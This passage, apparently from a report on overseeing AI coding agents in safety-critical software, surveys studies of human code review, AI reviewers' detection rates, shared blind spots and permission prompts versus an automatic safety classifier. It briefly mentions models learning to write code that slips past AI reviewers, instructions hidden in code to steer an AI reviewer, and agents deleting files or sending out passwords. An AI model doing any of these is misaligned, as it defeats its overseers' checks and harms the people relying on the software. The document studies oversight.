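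Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, tested agents' work more directly. They ran code before and after each of 30 merged changes that claimed to make a program faster. Eighteen delivered what they claimed, three helped less than claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 changed how the program behaved on inputs that the tests did not cover. Such a change isn't always a fault. The share may also differ elsewhere, because the researchers picked only fixes that came with a change to the tests. The pump's fault is of this kind, since the tests pass but the behaviour is wrong in a case that nobody tried.

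The same study suggests that such changes get through because the project has had good experience with the agent. Projects accepted 70% of speed fixes from agents with a good record in that project, and between 31% and 37% from agents with little or no record there. The study detected no such link between acceptance and a fix's tests or measurements. In one case, a fix for a calendar program came with the claim that it cut a calculation from six seconds to 70 milliseconds. One maintainer suggested a stricter limit for the new performance test, and another approved the change. The project merged it 1.1 hours after it arrived, and nobody reported repeating the measurement.

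Reviewers can sensibly save time by relying on a colleague's record, because a colleague's strengths and weaknesses change slowly. An agent's record is less reliable because its maker may replace the underlying model overnight. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues add that an agent presents risky and routine parts of a change with equal confidence, so the reviewer gets no hint about where to look harder. When they asked 17 practitioners to vote on the problems of reviewing AI-generated changes across several files, trust problems got 12 of the 17 votes for "dangerous".

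Reviewers also describe faults that are hard to spot without wide knowledge of the system. One developer told Newman and colleagues about an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but would have damaged the way almost everyone viewed their mail. The team realised this only after the code had gone in. In the survey that followed, 27% of respondents reported finding subtly incorrect code in at least half of their reviews. Among those who had reviewed code before AI tools arrived, 40% said this now happened more often and 26% said less often.

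AI-written code may be hard to review partly because it looks tidy. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, drew this idea from blog posts and online discussions in which developers describe approving polished code faster because it looks professional. The developers also describe a loss of intent, where nobody can explain why the code is the way it is and the reviewer has to work out its purpose before judging whether it serves that purpose. Agarwal and colleagues present both ideas as claims for later studies to test.

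### The eye-tracking experiment

People may also read code differently when they believe an AI wrote it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested this by misleading 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations. They took code from two open-source projects, written before October 2021, when neither ChatGPT nor GitHub Copilot was available. They shortened it into four Python files of about 77 lines each, then labelled some passages as the work of "CodeForgeAI", a tool that doesn't exist. Each label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code.

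Every participant reviewed all four files, two with labels and two without, and had up to ten minutes for each. The researchers varied which files had labels, so some people saw a passage with a label and others saw the same passage without one. Any difference in how the two groups read it therefore came from the label, not the code.

An eye tracker measured fixations and saccades. A fixation is a moment when the eye rests on one spot for more than 200 milliseconds, and the total length of the fixations shows how long someone looked at a passage. A saccade is the jump from one fixation to the next. Short saccades suggest close, line-by-line reading, and long ones suggest skimming.

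People looked at code for longer when it was labelled. On one six-line passage that took about 15 seconds, a label added about 5 seconds, or a third. On a more complex 25-line passage, it added about 15 seconds, or 60%. Labels made no meaningful difference on very short code. Saccades stayed the same length. Many participants said in interviews that they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but judged by saccade length, they had only spent more time on it.

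Of the 32 participants, 20 said they had judged all the code by the same criteria. The other 12 had looked for different things in the labelled code, depending on what they expected from AI. Those who trusted AI more checked style and consistency and worried less about logic, while those who trusted it less concentrated on logical errors. This is worrying for safety-critical software because a reviewer who has had good experiences with an agent may stop looking for mistakes that could hurt someone.

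Fourteen participants used the prompt in the label. Five treated it as a requirement and went back and forth between it and the code to check whether they matched. Seven read it first as an explanation of the code, and two used it both ways. Comparing code with a prompt can expose an agent's misreading, but only if the prompt is complete. If the pump engineer's prompt had left out the sentence about a second alarm, the agent's single timer would have matched it.

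The experiment did not measure whether the extra time helped participants find faults. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in all four files to make the task realistic, but they didn't count how many were found, and they told participants in advance that nobody would assess their performance. An earlier study they cite, by Chandrika and colleagues, suggests the extra time may have helped, since people who looked at faulty code for longer tended to find more of the bugs.

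They also cite a less encouraging study, in which Bertram and colleagues found that reviewers who believed a patch was machine-generated shifted their gaze from the code to the tests. The participants in the new experiment couldn't do this because they had no tests. A reviewer of the pump's code would have had two passing tests, both written by the agent.

### Shortcuts in everyday review

Developers who use agents every week have found ways to read less code. From 17 interviews in July and August 2025, Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four forms of oversight: setting limits beforehand ("a priori control"), planning with the agent ("co-planning"), watching it work ("real-time monitoring") and checking the finished work ("post hoc review"). Participants talked most about post hoc review.

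Participants found generated code hard to read because they hadn't written it. One compared it to reading someone else's handwriting. Another spent a long time working out where and how to change a font size. People who review an agent's code have to build from the finished text the understanding they would have gained by writing it.

The interviews revealed four shortcuts. Developers trusted the agent's plan, trusted passing tests, or skimmed the agent's summary, explanations or function names for anything odd. One had the agent draw a diagram of how data moved through a large change. Skimming can reveal a missing file or a pointless function, but the pump's timer would not have looked odd, because it would have had a sensible name and a place in the diagram.

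The remaining shortcut was to trust the agent in unfamiliar areas, where the developer couldn't judge the code anyway. One participant gave the same prompt to two different agents and felt more confident when their answers agreed. This is better than asking one agent twice, but it is weaker evidence than agreement between two engineers who worked separately, because two models may misread the prompt in the same way.

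Developers adjusted their effort to the stakes. They let agents run freely on prototypes and demonstrations, and one said that changes to a large existing system sometimes got a stricter review than a colleague's work would. The researchers regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to having more code than anyone can fully examine. A safety standard leaves less room for them. If a manufacturer records that an engineer compared the code with the requirement, an engineer must have done so, however good the plan looked.

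### How often a person reviews the code

In the records of a platform like GitHub, "reviewed", "reviewed by a person" and "approved" mean different things. A pull request can count as reviewed when only an AI tool has commented on it, or it can have comments from a person who never judged the code. Approval is a separate action. A person can approve a pull request without reading it or commenting, and sometimes an agent can approve it too.

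Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, separated the first two. They examined the same 33,596 agents' pull requests that Kraishan used, whether or not the project merged them. They also compared agents' and people's pull requests within projects that had both:

| Recorded review | Agents' changes, all projects | Agents' changes, projects with both | People's changes, projects with both |
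|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| By AI agents only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| By AI agents and people | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| By people only | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| **Any person took part** | **15.9%** | **30.1%** | **30.8%** |

In the first column, 38.6% of the changes count as reviewed, but a person took part in reviewing only 15.9%. The other two columns show that within the same projects, people took part about equally often whether the author was an agent or a colleague, which suggests that they don't neglect agents' code more than colleagues' code. Projects differ a great deal in how much they review.

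People's comments did differ depending on whether an agent or a human wrote the change. About 26% of their comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on human changes. Another 9% concerned automated tools such as test servers, compared with 5% on human changes. The researchers classed the remaining 66% as human review, compared with 94% on human changes, but that category includes remarks as brief as "thanks" or "LGTM" ("looks good to me"). The share of changes that a person evaluated is therefore lower than the figure in the last row of the table.

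It could also be higher, because some reviews may have gone unrecorded. A maintainer can read a change, find nothing wrong and merge it without commenting. A developer can check the agent's work in an editor before opening the pull request, or discuss it with a colleague. Duma and colleagues classed every pull request without comments as unreviewed, including any that a person had silently approved, because they could not distinguish these from pull requests that nobody had reviewed.

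This uncertainty is a problem for a safety-critical product because the manufacturer has to show an assessor that the review took place, and a careful reading that left no record can't serve as evidence. The opposite risk is that a reviewer fills in a complete record without reading the code.

More recent data show a sharp rise in review. Agarwal and colleagues examined merged pull requests from 2,860 public projects up to February 2026. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged changes from agents had no recorded human review. By February 2026 the share had fallen to about 12%, compared with about 14% for changes written by people. They note that this conflicts with a study by Yu and colleagues, in which individual reviewers of agents' code approved more and commented less over time. Both findings could be true if more people review agents' code but each reviews it less attentively.

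The same data give a less reassuring picture of who does the reviewing. Here Agarwal and colleagues worked out the shares for each project over the whole period and then averaged them, so that large projects would not dominate:

| People who took part in the review | Agents' merged changes | People's merged changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who started the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
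| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The share of agents' changes that were independently reviewed depends on whether the agent or the person who started it counts as the author. If the agent is the author, that person is a separate reviewer, and 65.5% of agents' changes had a human reviewer other than the author, compared with 48.0% of human changes. If the agent is only a tool, that person is reviewing their own work, and only 25.4% of agents' changes had an independent reviewer, about half the human share. Under the cautious interpretation of DO-178C, the developer is the engineer who gave the agent its task, so 25.4% is the relevant figure for aviation.

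Projects also seem to choose which changes to review. Among those that merged some changes without human review, agents' changes to tests went unreviewed 69% of the time, compared with 25% for bug fixes. Leaving tests unreviewed may be reasonable in a web application, where a poor test does little immediate harm, but it is more dangerous in safety-critical software, where people rely on tests as evidence that the code works.

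These are all public projects, many of them run by volunteers, and the figures could be quite different inside a company that makes brakes or pumps. Newman and colleagues surveyed developers at a large multinational software company, but they asked about developers' experiences and did not count reviews. Of those who answered the question, 15% said that at least half the time, a change they had wanted to review went in without them. Respondents reported no clear change in this since AI tools arrived.

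### How much code one person can read

Careful reading is slow. For code, Fagan gave rates of about 125 lines an hour for each person's preparation and 150 lines an hour for the meeting. The limit in Kemerer and Paulk's study is similar, at 200 lines an hour. One person needs about 67 hours to read 10,000 lines at 150 lines an hour, or 50 hours at 200. In a full Fagan inspection of the same code, four people would each prepare for 80 hours and then meet for 67, for a total of almost 590 hours of work.

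These rates are only a guide, because they come from 1970s languages and training exercises, and because a page of routine settings takes less time to review than a page of alarm timing. Reviewers today often go much faster. Participants in the eye-tracking experiment had at most ten minutes to review about 77 lines, which is at least 460 lines an hour, or three times Fagan's rate.

The median respondent to the survey by Newman and colleagues spent 6 to 10 hours a week on reviews, which is enough for 900 to 1,500 lines at 150 lines an hour. At that pace, one reviewer would need seven to eleven weeks to review 10,000 lines, and an agent can produce that much code in far less time.

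A single change can also take hours to read carefully. The median human change in Kraishan's data had 52 lines, about 21 minutes of careful reading, while the median change from Claude Code had 495 lines and would take 3.3 hours. In the projects that Agarwal and colleagues studied, the median time to merge an agent's change in May 2025 was about 20 minutes, long enough to read about 50 lines. By early 2026, it had risen to two or three hours. These times include any wait before someone looked at the change, but not any reading a developer did before submitting it.

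Reviewers notice the strain. Newman and colleagues received answers from 2,590 developers in July and August 2026, although each question went to only some of them. Between 638 and 905 people answered the questions about how often a problem occurred. Between 242 and 317, all of whom had reviewed code before AI tools arrived, compared the present with the past:

| Experience | At least half the time | Happens more often now | Happens less often now |
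|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| I felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| My review was less thorough than I wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| I spent extra time on a poorly explained change | 34% | 42% | 25% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

About 9% of the developers contacted took part, and those who were struggling may have been more willing to answer. All the figures are also respondents' own impressions. But the problems they reported are consistent with one another. Larger changes and less time lead to shallower reviews, and an author who can't explain the code leaves the reviewer to work it out. However, more respondents said that missing context in change descriptions had become rarer than said it had become more common, perhaps because AI tools write longer descriptions.

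In the survey, 71% agreed that their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. This shift could help with a fault like the pump's, because a reviewer who thinks about how the alarms should work together may ask what happens when a second one sounds. It would do little for the airliner in the previous section, where the design is correct but the rudder limit fails because one line of code mishandles a negative number. Only someone who reads that line closely will notice the mistake.

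Another response is to make whoever submits the code do more of the work. The 239 practitioners whom Rahman and colleagues surveyed were willing to review an AI-written change if it had a limited scope, a clear reason, evidence beyond the automatic tests, and a person who would answer questions and take responsibility for it after the merge. When these are missing, the reviewer has to supply them, a burden the researchers call "reviewability debt".

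Newman and colleagues found similar preferences when they asked developers which measures, apart from AI reviewing tools, helped most. Each developer could name two. 27% named an expectation that authors review their own changes before submitting them, 26% named more information about the author's intent, and 11% named a limit on the size or complexity of a change. Such a limit makes each review easier to manage, but 10,000 lines split into fifty changes still take 67 hours to read.

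## AI reviewers beside or in place of the human reviewer

An AI model can review a change in minutes, so many teams use one to help reviewers who can't keep up. The AI can comment before the person reads the code, which may influence where they look, or after they have read it without help. It can also review the code alone, in which case the review stops only the faults the AI finds.

AI review is already common. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 93% of developers had seen comments from an AI review bot on changes they were reviewing, and 82% had used AI in their own reviewing. Some 39% to 46%, depending on the type of use, used AI to draft comments that a person then checked, and 13% to 23% let AI post comments by itself.

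### When the AI comments first

An early experiment suggests that reviewers look mainly at the code the AI flags. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues asked 29 developers, nearly all of them working professionals, to review small Java and Python programs. The researchers had planted 48 issues in the programs, including logic errors, duplicated code and documentation that didn't match the code. They analysed 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions. Reviewers started from nothing in the first condition and from a review by ChatGPT, using GPT-4, in the second. In the third, they started from a review that listed every planted issue, which the researchers had written but described to participants as automatic.

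| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Issues of any kind in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines that reviewers commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time per review (mean) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

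Reviewers kept 89% of the issues that ChatGPT had raised. This made their reviews longer, but most of the additional issues were minor, and the reviewers found no more of the planted issues than people who worked alone. ChatGPT's own reviews had contained 42% of the planted issues on average, so the reviewers added few to those. Two outside developers rated the planted issues as more severe than the others that ChatGPT raised. In one Java program, ChatGPT missed a line that converted numbers to base 8 instead of the required base 16.

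The experiment was small, and although the estimated effect of ChatGPT's review on the odds of finding a planted issue was almost zero, the margin of error runs from about half the odds to about double. The differences in time were not statistically significant either. Current models are much better at finding faults than GPT-4 was. But the influence on where people look could still matter with a better model, because a reviewer who follows the AI's comments is less likely to find what the AI missed.

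Earlier comments can sometimes broaden a review. In an experiment by Spadini and colleagues, cited by Tufano and colleagues, 85 people reviewed code, some of them with existing comments visible. Those comments helped reviewers find certain kinds of bug they would otherwise have overlooked. An AI comment about a missing check might likewise prompt a person to look for missing checks elsewhere.

Evidence from companies on whether AI saves reviewers time is mixed. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes two randomised trials at Meta of a tool that responds to human reviewers' comments. For each comment, it writes a patch, a small code change meant to resolve the comment, but it does not look for faults itself. In the first trial, in October and November 2024, both reviewers and code authors saw the patches. Changes spent 5.5% longer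 in review than in a control group without patches, and reviewers spent 6.7% more time looking at them. Meta found that reviewers were checking the AI's patches on top of their other work. In the second trial, Meta collapsed the patches on reviewers' screens but left them visible to code authors, and review times no longer differed significantly from the control group's.

By contrast, *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) cites an experiment with more than 200 engineers in which an AI review assistant cut average review time by 23%. That saving is useful only if the shorter reviews find as many faults. The Meta trials measured review time but not fault detection, so they can't show whether the extra time was wasted. In safety-critical work, even a modest rise in the detection rate would justify a 5% longer review.

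### When the AI comments afterwards

Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's review only after the human reviewer has submitted their own. The reviewer then chooses where to look without the AI's influence, and the AI's review can still point out issues they missed. Tufano and colleagues didn't test this arrangement, and they don't expect it to save time.

When the person reviews the code before the AI comments, the manufacturer of a safety-critical product also gets a record of what the person found unaided, and can occasionally plant a fault to check whether reviewers still find them. If the AI comments first, the record mixes its findings with the reviewer's, and a reviewer who has stopped reading closely can still submit a long list of sensible comments.

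Having the human review first doesn't by itself prevent reliance on the AI, because a reviewer who knows that an AI will check the code next may read it less carefully. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) said that OpenAI's review model comments on every pull request in its internal repositories. More than 80% of developers' reactions to these comments are positive. But Trębacz said that people were starting to rely on the AI review as verification, and could take its thumbs-up to mean that code was safe to release. OpenAI tracks how often problems get through, and she said this was not yet a prominent problem.

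### How developers respond to AI comments

Outside experiments, developers act on most AI comments but reject many. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) analysed 54,713 comments by three AI tools in 341 public Python projects, counting a comment as resolved if someone on the project had marked its thread resolved. The rate was 72.9% for GitHub Copilot, 67.2% for Cursor and 54.8% for Codex. The paper also cites a study by Goldman and colleagues in which 60% to 70% of AI comments stayed unresolved, so the share depends heavily on the setting.

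A low resolution rate does not necessarily mean the comments are worse. About 88% of the resolved comments from Codex and Cursor concerned functional defects, compared with 18% of Copilot's, which dealt more with style, structure and documentation. Developers can also resolve a thread without changing anything, or fix the problem and leave the thread open. Of 470 discussions of unresolved comments, 114 showed that the developer had accepted the suggestion. In another 112, the developer said the code was intentional, and in 67 the AI was wrong.

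The strongest predictor of resolution was whether the comment included replacement code the developer could apply directly. Developers were less likely to act on long and complex comments. This could be a problem for the infusion pump, whose mute function has one timer for all alarms when it needs one for each. A comment about that fault would have to explain a sequence of two alarms and propose a redesign, while a comment about a variable name could come with a one-click fix.

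In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 89% said they check whether AI comments on the changes they review are valid. Checking can be slow. Trębacz recalled several comments on her own code that she had thought were wrong, and discovered only after an hour's work that the AI was right. Positive reactions and resolved threads also give no information about faults that an AI reviewer did not mention.

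### How many faults AI reviewers find

The best AI reviewers now find about three quarters of known security flaws in real code changes. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, collected 265 changes that had introduced a vulnerability into widely used software such as the Firefox browser. They gave each AI agent the diff, the description of the change and the surrounding code, but no hint about the flaw. An agent got credit only if another AI model judged that it had explained the cause of the flaw.

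Grok 4.6 found 78.1% of the flaws, GPT-6 sol 76.2%, GLM 5.3 74.7% and Claude Opus 5.5 74.0%. The differences between these four were not statistically significant. The other four models ranged from 59.2% down to 32.5%. Progress is fast. GPT-6 sol found 58 flaws that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 sol, had missed, and it missed only 4 that the older model had found.

In 68% of the cases where an agent missed a flaw, it reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong explanation. One nine-line change to curl, a program for transferring data, left a pointer to memory that the program might already have released. All eight agents commented on the file, but four described a memory leak instead. Someone who fixed the leak might well leave the vulnerability in place.

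Detection also depended on the kind of fault. On average, the agents detected nearly three in four memory-handling errors and about half of logic errors. Detection fell below 40% when a flaw's cause spanned five or more files. The faults in the pump and in the airliner's rudder limit are both logic errors, so the rate for logic errors is more relevant here, although neither fault would count as a security flaw.

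Yang and colleagues did not measure false alarms. Every change in the main test contained a flaw, and an agent could list any number of suspected flaws. Even for the best agents, the first item listed was the real flaw in only about half of the changes, so a developer who read only that item would miss many flaws the agent had found. Trębacz described the same trade-off at OpenAI, where GPT-5 found more real issues but also raised more false ones when asked for every possible issue.

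Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, measured both kinds of error. They took 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django, a toolkit for building websites. All 90 passed a standard benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong by stricter tests and a further check of each patch. Three Claude models then judged every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work the model does before it answers. The models could run the code and write their own tests.

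| Model and effort | Detection rate (55 wrong patches) | False-alarm rate (35 correct patches) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 33% | 6% |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 53% | 6% |
| Opus 5.5, high | 55% | 6% |
| Sonnet 5.5, low | 35% | 6% |
| Sonnet 5.5, medium | 40% | 9% |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 51% | 9% |
| Haiku 5.5, low | 22% | 6% |
| Haiku 5.5, medium | 36% | 20% |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 49% | 11% |

Even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong patches. Roughly one in six Django patches that pass the ordinary tests are wrong. Shen and colleagues estimate that if incoming patches were wrong at that rate, about one in eleven of the patches that Opus accepted at high effort would still be wrong. Two of the three researchers work for a company whose product uses AI review in this way, so they had no obvious reason to understate the reviewers' performance.

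The three models accepted wrong patches 290 times. In 111 of those reviews, the written feedback described the defect that made the patch wrong, and in another 64 it described part of it. A merge gate that uses only the verdict lets these patches through, but a person who reads the feedback can learn of the defect and overrule the verdict. An AI reviewer can therefore be considerably more useful beside a person than its pass or fail decisions suggest.

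The reviewers may have had a reason to pass these patches. They were instructed to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered, and the requirement was often vague. A later analysis by an AI model concluded that, for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request didn't call for the behaviour that the strict test checked. It found that the request clearly called for that behaviour in only 6 cases, and Opus at medium or high effort caught 5 of those. Six patches are too few for a reliable rate, but the result suggests that AI reviewers do better when the requirement is explicit. Safety-critical projects have an advantage here because they already have to write detailed requirements to meet their standards.

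Cuadron and Gupta (2026) got a worse result in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. They asked AI models whether finished pieces of code were correct, and the answers were right 53% of the time, barely better than a coin flip. The code came from a test in which agents handled chains of 20 programming requests, each building on the code from the last. Agents usually didn't notice their mistakes, and a request that built on an unnoticed mistake failed about twice as often. In another version of the test, when a request failed tests that the agent hadn't written and couldn't see, the agent was told only that verification had failed and had one chance to repair the code. The share of chains that ended with fully working code rose from 51% to 59%.

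### When the author and the reviewer share a blind spot

If the same AI model writes and reviews the code, any fact it gets wrong will be wrong in both the code and the review. Trębacz said that OpenAI's code writer and code reviewer were part of the same Codex model. She also warned that models might learn to write code that gets past the reviewer.

Zietsman (2026) explored such gaps in knowledge with three small experiments. In each experiment, AI models reviewed five short functions five times each. Every function had one planted bug. Zietsman also wrote executable specifications, which are examples of the required behaviour that a computer can run as tests.

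In the first experiment, the bugs were textbook mistakes, such as a wrong rule for leap years, and Claude found all of them every time. The second experiment used code that was wrong only by the conventions of a particular field. Claude found three of these bugs in all five runs and a fourth in four of them. It never found the fifth, a wrong method for estimating an interest rate between two known rates. In every run on that code, it raised a different concern and declared the code correct.

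The third experiment used reviewers from several companies:

| Subject of the function | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve fuel for aircraft | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Boundary of the "gas day" in energy trading | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Ship identification numbers | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
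| Electricity bills | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The fuel function should have required reserve fuel for 30 minutes of flight in a jet and 45 minutes in a piston aircraft, but the planted bug swapped the two. Claude said in all five runs that the swapped figures were the correct international rule. If Claude had written this function from a vague request, it could easily have made the same mistake and then approved the code. None of the four models noticed that the medical function accepted a code for the external cause of an injury as the main diagnosis.

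The executable specifications caught all 15 bugs, but Zietsman wrote them knowing where the bugs were. A real team would have to come up with the right examples without knowing that. The bugs were also planted, so the experiments show gaps in the reviewers' knowledge, not the mistakes the same models make when writing code. Five failures on one function count as one consistent gap. The 15 hand-picked functions show that such gaps exist, that models from different companies can share them, and that a suitable test can catch a bug that several AI reviewers miss. They can't show how common the gaps are.

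An AI reviewer from a different company may help, but only if it is capable. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 Claude-generated pieces, which included code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by Claude together found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by a different model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest of the other models, so the gain could come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The records of Claude's reviews are also incomplete, and Song excluded one set whose origin was uncertain.

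*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) shows that a reviewing model can break working code when it is allowed to change it. When Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed Codex's drafts, it fixed 26 that had failed their tests and broke 5 that had passed. When Codex reviewed Claude's drafts, it fixed 3 and broke 13. Claude's reviews of its own drafts fixed 3 and broke 3.

Different companies' models also miss many of the same things. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the eight agents together found 242 of the 265 security flaws. They would have missed far fewer than the remaining 23 if each agent's misses were unrelated to the others'. Song cites a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models, which found that larger and more accurate models made more similar errors. As models improve, their blind spots could therefore become rarer but harder for another AI model to catch.

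A written requirement gives the reviewer something besides its own knowledge to check the code against. Zietsman discovered this by accident when, in a first attempt at the second experiment, descriptions inside the code stated the conventions and Claude could check the code against them. Zietsman had to remove those statements to test Claude's own knowledge. For the pump, the equivalent is to give the AI reviewer the full requirement, including the sentence about a second alarm, and to have a person turn that sentence into a test. The test fails on the single timer regardless of the AI's knowledge of alarms.

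### The argument for ending mandatory human review

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that most software no longer needs a person to read every change. Monperrus claims that AI agents can serve every purpose of code review at lower cost, that people can't give real assurance about AI-written code, and that human review of routine changes now costs more than it is worth. He proposes that a separate AI agent review each change and bring in a person only if the agent is uncertain or the change is risky.

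The claim about purposes is strongest for style and routine checks, where the AI has the whole project available and doesn't get tired. The evidence on finding defects is less favourable. The best agents caught 74% to 78% of security flaws, compared with 59% for human reviewers in one earlier experiment, but the two groups reviewed different code under different conditions. No setting caught more than 55% of the plausible but wrong patches. Eight AI reviewers together still missed 23 security flaws, although Monperrus expects several reviewers to compensate for each other's misses.

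He also calls AI reviews deterministic, meaning the same code always gets the same result. When Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of Opus's reviews, every verdict stayed the same. But in Zietsman's experiments, the same model sometimes found a bug in one run and missed it in another.

Code review is also supposed to spread knowledge of the code through the team. Monperrus suggests that agents can write explanations and up-to-date documentation at each merge. He accepts that teams could lose informal conversations where people learn from one another, and proposes pair programming and mentoring in their place. For a medical device, this knowledge is useful years later, when an engineer has to work out why a pump didn't sound an alarm.

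Monperrus has a stronger case when he says that human review can't keep up, because agents produce code much faster than people can read it carefully. His claim that the assurance from human review is "illusory" goes too far. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, people who reviewed without AI found half of the planted issues. That detection rate is a poor basis for releasing a pump, but it is similar to Claude's best result on the wrong patches.

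A review by Opus at high effort averaged 12 cents and took less than a minute, which is far cheaper than an engineer's time. But the comparison also has to include the consequences of missed faults. Replacing the human reviewer could well save money on a web application, but for a pump, catching even a few more faults can justify many hours of human review. Whether to keep the human reviewer depends on how many faults a person finds after the AI has finished, which none of these studies measured.

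In response to the objection that an AI reviewer may share blind spots with the AI that wrote the code, Monperrus recommends specialised reviewers for security. In tests by Yang and colleagues, one such tool raised a model's detection rate by 7.7 percentage points, while another lowered it by 8.3. Monperrus also acknowledges that an attacker could hide instructions to the AI reviewer in the code, and that nobody has fully solved this problem.

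His proposal keeps human approval for high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable. The pump's alarm and the airliner's rudder limit both fall under this exception. His argument applies more readily to other software these manufacturers write, such as an internal web page that displays test results. But a fault in that page can still matter if engineers use it to decide whether a pump is safe to release.

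The exception doesn't solve the problem Monperrus describes. If people tend to approve AI-written code because it looks correct and the tests pass, they may do the same with regulated code, and legal accountability doesn't make a fault easier to see.

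## Approving an agent's individual actions

A code reviewer, human or AI, judges what the agent has written. But an agent can also do harm that doesn't appear in the diff, such as deleting test records or sending a password to an outside server. To prevent this, the tools that run coding agents can require a person to approve each action before it happens.

### What happens at a permission prompt

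Suppose the agent working on the infusion pump proposes the command `make clean && make`, which should delete the old build files and recompile the code. The tool pauses the agent and shows the command to the engineer, who can allow it, refuse it, or allow it and all similar commands from then on.

Approval prompts add up quickly. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (March 2026) says that Claude Code's default settings asked for approval of every file edit and every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer). In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) quote a practitioner who said that approving everything defeats the point of being faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

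Even a careful reader may not be able to tell from a command's text alone what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a `make` command that deletes only old build files in one project but deletes the source code and its history in another. The effect depends on a file of build instructions that the approval prompt doesn't show. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products show just the raw command on a single line.

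*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that weaknesses in user approval contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for a sound decision. Some reports had both problems.

### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's alternative to permission prompts is auto mode, in which an AI classifier decides whether each action is safe enough to run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the classifier with people. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They answered permission prompts while working in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the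 text was different, so approving it did no harm.

The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, a detection rate of 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full comparison:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
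| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers refused only 6 (about 5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through. Requiring both to approve a command would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level.

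Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the result in the announcement that auto mode would become the default on most plans. The announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands used in the test. If they resembled the examples Anthropic used to design the classifier, 89% would overstate how well it blocks other dangerous commands. The announcement also gives no false-alarm rate for this experiment, which matters because a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

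The testers didn't own the code and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed it, so an engineer protecting months of work might read more carefully. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. The planted commands were also blatant. In ordinary work, a dangerous command is often a plausible step towards what the user asked for, and so is harder for both people and classifiers to recognise.

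No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment. The programmer and commentator Simon Willison accepts that constant approval requests don't lead to safe behaviour. But he points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands, and he asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims (Willison, 2026).

### Approvals and harm in real sessions

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. An approval rate doesn't show how many dangerous commands users let through, so the planted commands are better evidence of inattention.

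Many users have also stopped the prompts from appearing. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that allowed some shell commands automatically, and many of these rules covered any code written in a particular language, such as Python. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

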